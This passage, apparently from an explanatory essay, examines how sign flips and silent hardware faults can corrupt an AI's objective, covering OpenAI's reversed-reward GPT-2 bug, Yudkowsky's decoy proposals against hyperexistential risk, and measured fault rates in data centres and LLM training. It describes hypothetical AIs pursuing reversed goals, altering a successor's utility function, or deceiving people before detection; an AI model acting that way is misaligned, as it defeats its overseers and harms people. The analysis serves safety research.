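| Gibberish | −1 | 40 | −5 | **5** | −3 |

One reversal alone makes gibberish score highest, which leaves the model useless, but with both reversals the scoring still favours natural text, and the model learns to write the text people would like least. Raters had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening was. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

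The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving anyone who rates the text a way to halt the run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line.

This was a software error, and a random hardware fault that corrupted a single reward would have affected training far less. But a program could store a weight of 1 for r and a separate weight, β, for the penalty. Flipping the sign bit of r's weight would then reverse r and leave the penalty unchanged, the same combination that OpenAI's bug produced.

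Like a quantilizer's base distribution, the penalty keeps the model close to something trusted, but it protects much less against an enormous score. Ziegler and colleagues show that ideal training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β), where r is the text's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a lasting false score of 999,999,999 would multiply a text's probability by e to the power of about ten billion before rescaling. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never multiplies a text's probability by more than 100.

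### A decoy for a reversed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky was concerned about sign flips in AIs far more powerful than GPT-2. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. If an AI contains an exact description of what people value, V, a small change could make it maximise −V. Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI's design as far as possible from any design that would maximise −V.

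He first considers adding a decoy, W, to the utility function:

U = V + W

Under the decoy term W in the utility function U, the worst possible event is for somebody to write a particular meaningless string on a piece of paper. If a cosmic ray reverses U, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper with that string written on them. Everyone still dies, but Yudkowsky counts this as no worse than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. The decoy could also help against extortion, because anyone threatening the AI would threaten to produce those pieces of paper instead of something people fear.

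The depot could use a red flag as its decoy. Driving Route B with the flag on the van does no harm, but W gives it −100.

| Plan | V | W | U | U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Route B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Route C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | **−0.1** |
| Route B with a flag | 0.5 | −100 | −99.5 | **99.5** | −100.5 |

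If U is reversed, the van flies the flag and ten parcels arrive on time. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the decoy fails if the error reverses only V. Flying the flag then still gets a terrible score, so the van takes Route C.

Yudkowsky rejects the simple decoy for another reason. An AI that maximises U wants to prevent the paper from existing. It might realise that nobody would be likely to make the paper, or threaten to, if W didn't mention it. The AI could then reduce the risk by leaving W out of its successor's utility function. This is an exception to the usual argument that an agent protects its goals, because removing part of this goal helps to achieve it.

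In his patched version, W concerns an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would not prevent the event, so the AI has less reason to delete W. The designers would have to make W weak enough that the AI spent only a little effort preventing the event and did not neglect V. The patch does not protect against an error in V alone.

The same LessWrong discussion contains an alternative that a commenter credited to Stuart Armstrong. The AI maximises X × U, where U is between 0 and 1 and X is a trivial feature that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. In the depot, X could be 1 if the van's radio is on and −1 if it is off. The planner normally takes Route A with the radio on, for a score of 0.9. If a sign flip reverses the product, the planner takes Route A with the radio off and still scores 0.9. Reversing either X or U alone has the same effect.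 However, this doesn't help if the error is inside U, such as one that makes late parcels count as punctual.

### Leaving out the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky would prefer early advanced AIs not to represent the worst outcomes at all. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would have no complete description of human values, and no description of what people consider worse than death. Reversing its utility function might still kill everyone, but would not direct the AI towards anything worse.

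The depot could do something similar by giving every route that delivers ten parcels or fewer on time the same score of 0.5. Routes B and C would then tie, so a sign flip would no longer make the planner prefer Route C to Route B. But a working planner would have no preference between them either, and might choose Route C if floods closed Route A.

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same essay, objected that such an AI would have no preference if it had to choose between everyone dying and something worse. Another reader couldn't see how an AI could learn what people value without learning equally well what they dislike, since value is mostly a matter of comparison. Yudkowsky suggests in the essay that people labelling examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. He admits that a simple error might still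 lead the AI to the true V.

He doesn't ask for this much separation from every disaster. A calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. He thinks trying to prevent errors may also be the best anyone can do about ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction are a much narrower range of possibilities, so they are easier to stay away from.

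### Whether anyone would notice

Some people in the LessWrong discussion thought that training would almost certainly reveal a reversed objective. One commenter had made this mistake many times, and the system had failed to learn. The commenter saw less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because it would need time to learn how to deceive people and its behaviour would look wrong long before then. The commenter expected such bugs to happen again but not to have a large impact.

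Another participant was less reassured because the bug had already happened at a major AI company. This participant lowered their estimate from roughly one in 3,000 to one in 30,000, which still seemed far too high for an outcome this bad. A third thought an extra hour reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. That is probably true, but reading the code would not reveal a bit that flips later.

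OpenAI's case fits both views. Nobody stopped the run before it finished, but anyone who read the finished model's output could see that something was wrong, and the model could not have prevented OpenAI from switching it off.

The first commenter made an exception for an AI that already knows a great deal about the world and is then given a goal as a program, which it interprets literally. The commenter thought such an AI could have this sort of bug, but seriously doubted that people would build AI that way. Chantiel's planner works in much this way, because it is already good at searching when someone gives it a utility function. If a sign bit flipped after that, there would be no training run in which to notice it.

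## How often hardware corrupts a computation, and what follows

Every remedy described so far takes computing time, requires engineering work or reduces the planner's performance. Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how often hardware silently produces wrong results, and on how much harm those results do compared with everything else that can go wrong with an AI. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the harm would be comparatively small.

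### How much of the risk is hardware?

The commenter estimates that at least 80 per cent of the risk comes from not knowing how to design an AI with the right goals, and most of the rest from building it wrongly, which leaves less than 10 per cent for hardware and all other causes combined.

The commenter offered these figures as opinion, without data, but gave three reasons for them. Software is unreliable in every field, whereas hardware is fairly reliable. Most accidental hardware failures crash the running program instead of making it produce wrong results. Rowhammer is mostly an attack, in which somebody works hard to create exactly the wrong operating conditions.

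Chantiel answered that searching for the highest score makes a planner far more exposed to hardware faults than an ordinary program is. But a strong search also finds mistakes in the code and in the objective, as it did in Feldt's simulated aircraft landings. If searching harder raises all these risks, hardware's share of the total may hardly change.

Chantiel's scenario assumes a correct utility function and bug-free code, which rules out the commenter's two main causes of failure. The two positions are therefore compatible, since hardware faults could be a tiny part of the danger today and still be a large part of what remains once the other problems are solved.

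Two of the commenter's reasons are that hardware is fairly reliable and that its faults usually stop the program. Companies that run huge numbers of machines have published data on both.

### From one in a million to one in a thousand

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) write in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* that earlier research on silent errors concentrated on cosmic rays and typically assumed about one fault per million devices. Meta, where they work, found a rate of about one in a thousand. They argue that a rate this high points to problems in the silicon itself as well as to particles.

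Google reported something similar in 2021 in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues), which gave the name "mercurial" to processor cores that develop silent errors. (A core is a unit of a processor that can run a program independently.) These cores had passed the manufacturer's tests, and Google noticed them because they caused disruption across a large fleet of servers. According to the abstract, a small change to a program can greatly change its reliability on such a core.

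Google reported only an approximate rate of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) were more precise in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. They tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, in 28 data centres across 14 countries. The processor manufacturer supplied 633 test programs and confirmed every faulty processor the team reported.

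Tests found faults in 3.61 processors per 10,000. About 90 per cent of these were caught before the processors went into service. Regular tests in service found the rest, 0.348 per 10,000 or about one in 29,000, including some in processors that had already passed several rounds. The overall rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 depending on the processor's design, and newer designs were not consistently better.

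All these rates depend on how thoroughly people test their machines. Meta tests machines thoroughly when they are out of service for maintenance, and runs millisecond-long tests while they work normally. Meta (2022) reports that the short tests can find 70 per cent of the faults within 15 days, while the thorough tests may take about six months to find the same faults. Only the thorough tests can find the other 30 per cent. Alibaba also encountered faults that its test programs missed.

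Thousands of processors work correctly for every one that doesn't, but a large AI company may use tens of thousands at once, so it will probably have a few bad ones.

### What a faulty processor gets wrong

A faulty processor usually gives correct answers. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a processor that multiplies 3 by 5 correctly but gets 10 when it multiplies 3 by 4. In a real case at Meta, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, and a database lost rows as a result. Processors can also develop faults as they age. In one of Meta's experiments, a processor performed the same calculations correctly every day for six months and then failed.

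Wang and colleagues took 27 of Alibaba's faulty processors, repeated the tests each had failed, and counted the errors. Errors occurred more than once a minute in just over half of the processor-test pairs. The rates ranged from about one error in 100 minutes to hundreds per minute.

Heat often made the errors more frequent. On six of the 27 processors, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One test on one processor produced errors only above 59°C, which is well within the normal range. It ran for several days below that temperature without an error. Another processor had a defective core that made errors only when the other cores were busy, because they heated it. A long search for plans keeps a processor busy and hot, so it may produce more errors than ordinary work does.

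Most wrong results in floating-point numbers were only slightly wrong, because the flipped bits were usually in the fraction. Large errors were much more common in whole numbers:

| Type of number | Size of the errors |
|---|---|
| 64-bit floating-point | 99.9% were below 0.02% of the correct value |
| 32-bit floating-point | 80% were below 5% |
| 32-bit whole number | 40% were above 100% |

This matters to the depot, whose computer counts the on-time parcels as a 32-bit whole number before dividing by 20. Route C's count is 2, and 26 of the 32 possible single-bit flips would raise it to 34 or more, above Route A's 18. Only two of the 32 possible flips in Route C's final score would put it ahead of Route A. A range check would catch all 26 flips in the count, because the van carries only 20 parcels.

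Of the flips, 51 per cent changed a 0 to a 1 and the rest changed a 1 to a 0, so they showed no general tendency to raise or lower a number. But a particular processor running a particular test tended to flip the same bits again and again. On one processor, 72 per cent of the flips in 16-bit whole numbers changed a 0 to a 1, which makes a positive number larger unless the flipped bit is the sign bit. A planner on such a processor could get inflated scores repeatedly.

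### Interruptions during large training runs

The best evidence for the commenter's claim that hardware faults usually stop the program comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, described in 2024. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about reliable data storage, cites 419 unexpected interruptions to that training in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 graphics chips, or about one every three hours.

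*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption, which is 1.4 per cent of the total, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

These figures support the commenter, but they can include only the silent errors that someone eventually noticed. Ma and colleagues show how easily people might miss the others.

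Researchers worked with a cloud computing company to obtain 15 servers that had failed its tests because of silent errors. They trained the same model simultaneously on a faulty server and a healthy one. Healthy servers gave identical results down to the last bit, so any difference between the two came from a fault.

In a comparison of individual steps of the calculation, 12 of the 15 faulty servers made errors. The worst got nearly 3 per cent of the values wrong in one part of the model, while the mildest got fewer than one in a hundred trillion wrong. Some of the wrong values were far from the correct ones. On one server, the average relative error in one part of the calculation reached nearly ten trillion, though a relative error can be very large when the correct value is close to zero. Real chips can therefore produce enormous errors like the one in Chantiel's scenario.

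The faults usually had a modest effect on training. They altered the gradient that guides each training step by at most 5.1 per cent of its size. The loss looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, so anyone watching only the loss would not have noticed that the weights were slowly drifting apart.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on a healthy server answered 90.8 per cent of the test questions correctly, and those trained on most of the faulty servers did about as well. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training questions had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty server the loss rose sharply near the end of training, and the finished model answered none of the questions correctly.

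These servers had failed tests, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common faulty servers are. Each model also ran entirely on one faulty server, whereas a large training run would normally combine a few faulty servers with thousands of healthy ones.

The experiment also gives reason for caution about two of the remedies. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect the faults with checksums for matrix multiplication, which are similar in principle to Freivalds' check. They thought that repeating calculations might be the best method. The faults were also difficult to measure. One server rarely made errors when they compared it with a healthy one after every part of the model, but made them at every training step when they compared less often. They suggest that the frequent comparisons reduced the errors by leaving the chips less busy.

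### Newer experiments on training

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied how faults spread through LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters during training. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others permanently changed the weights. They propose watching for suspicious changes to the weights and recalculating the latest training step whenever one appears. In their experiments, this effectively limited the damage.

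Some faults also produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores when a calculation has no meaningful answer. NaN spreads because any sum that includes it is also NaN. Checking whether a score is higher than NaN always returns false, so if a planner stored NaN as the first plan's score, no later plan could replace it and the planner would choose the first plan.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced faults while training two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. While the model was making predictions, the effect of a fault depended heavily on its location. Lasting damage came from faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly the model attends to each earlier word. While the weight changes were being calculated, location mattered much less than the exponents of the numbers involved.

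Their protection recalculates the queries and keys, checks for abnormal values elsewhere and rescales the gradients. It kept training close to normal even with frequent faults, and slowed it by only 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. So engineers can protect the most vulnerable parts without repeating the whole computation. A planner's designers could likewise protect the evaluator's final steps and the comparison between plans.

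None of these studies measures how many AI chips in a whole fleet are faulty. The only fleet-wide rates here are for the older, general-purpose processors at Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### One bit in a network and one bit in a score

A trained language model depends on billions of weights, so a flipped bit in one of them usually matters less than a flipped bit in a planner's score. Suppose the model multiplies 4,096 weights, each about 0.02 in size, by inputs of about 1 or −1 and adds the results. The sum will typically be about 1.3 in size.

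Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Of the 16 possible single-bit flips in this weight, 15 change the sum by 0.3 or less, and most of those change it by less than 0.05. The other flip, in the top exponent bit, changes the weight to about 7 × 10³⁶, which is far larger than everything else in the sum.

The same bit is dangerous in a planner's score. A language model with an enormous weight will probably write nonsense, but a planner with an enormous score will carry out a complete, workable plan that is wrong. People are more likely to notice the nonsense, and it is less likely to achieve anything.

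Neither error is aimed at a particular outcome if a random fault causes it. But an attacker could aim one, and in 2025 researchers reported that people can deliberately cause memory errors on some graphics chips.

### Solar radiation and the Airbus A320

In late 2025, a suspected hardware error affected thousands of aircraft. On 30 October, a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height without a command from the pilots. Several passengers were hurt, and the aircraft made an emergency landing in Tampa. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family, as shown by a recent incident. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports, citing industry sources, that this was the JetBlue flight.

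Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* traces the problem to the elevator and aileron computer, which turns the pilot's control stick inputs into movements of the aircraft. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question.

Airbus told airlines to protect the aircraft before the next routine flight by changing the software, hardware or both, according to Dagouret (2025), in *Airbus annonce des mesures de précaution concernant la flotte A320*. On about two-thirds of the affected aircraft, this meant restoring an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours. Hundreds of others might also need new hardware.

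Going back to an older program does not stop radiation from reaching the chip, so if doing so made the aircraft safe, the older program presumably coped better with corrupted data. This supports limiting the harm a wrong number can do, since a company that can't prevent the error may still be able to write software that tolerates it.

The incident also weakens Chantiel's contrast between planners and ordinary programs. As Reporter.gr describes it, the aircraft's computer was following the pilot's commands, not searching for the best of a trillion plans. A machine that acts directly on a wrong number can be dangerous even if it does no searching.

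The science writer Mark Thompson (2026) reports in *The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* that by August 2026, researchers studying radiation on commercial flights were citing the A320 case as proof that the danger is real. The researchers proposed a radiation scale to help airlines decide when to reroute or ground flights during solar storms.

### Which rates fit the selection formula

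The formula for the chance that a corrupted plan wins, 1 − (1 − p)^N, needs the probability p that one evaluation gives a spuriously huge score. The field studies measure something else, the share of processors that are faulty. We can use this share to work out how likely a search is to include at least one faulty processor:

| Share of processors that are faulty | Search on one processor | Search on 10,000 processors |
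|---|---|---|
| 0.348 per 10,000 (Alibaba, found in service) | 0.003% | 29% |
| 3.61 per 10,000 (Alibaba, all tests) | 0.04% | 97% |
| 10 per 10,000 (Meta) | 0.1% | 99.995% |

The top row is probably the most relevant to a company that tests its processors before using them. But even if a faulty processor is included, other things must also go wrong before the AI chooses a corrupted plan.

We have to guess how often the faulty processor would miscalculate a score. Suppose it does so once a minute, a fairly typical error rate in the tests that Alibaba's faulty processors failed. If 10,000 processors each score a million plans per second, a search of a trillion plans takes 100 seconds. The faulty processor would miscalculate about 1.7 scores in that time.

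If the errors are in 64-bit floating-point scores, fewer than one in 1,000 would change the score by more than 0.02 per cent. The chance that a corrupted plan wins by more than that margin is then less than 0.06 per cent. If the errors are in 32-bit whole numbers, such as the depot's parcel counts, about 40 per cent would change the number by more than its correct value. Without a range check, the chance that a corrupted plan wins could then be as high as 16 per cent.

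Both figures are well below the 63 per cent in the earlier illustration, but they are rough. They probably overstate how often an ordinary evaluator would go wrong, because the once-a-minute rate comes from tests that had already exposed the fault. But they also leave out small errors that grow in later steps.

We can't get p for transient faults from these sources. The A320 case is one incident, with no count of how many calculations went right. Llama 3's six interruptions work out at one per 3.5 million chip-hours, but undetected errors would make the true rate higher. Design faults like the Pentium's have no single rate, because the rate depends on which calculations the planner runs.

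The biggest gap is the effect of the search itself. Companies test their processors with fixed programs that imitate ordinary work, and these can easily miss a fault that depends on particular numbers. In one group of tens of thousands of Alibaba's processors, 560 of the 633 test programs found no faults. A planner tries a huge variety of inputs, and if faults cluster, one false score may lead it to others. The probability p would then rise during the search, and the evaluations would no longer be independent.

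Someone could measure this by running the same search on a faulty server and a healthy one, as Ma and colleagues did with training, and counting how often the chosen plans differ.
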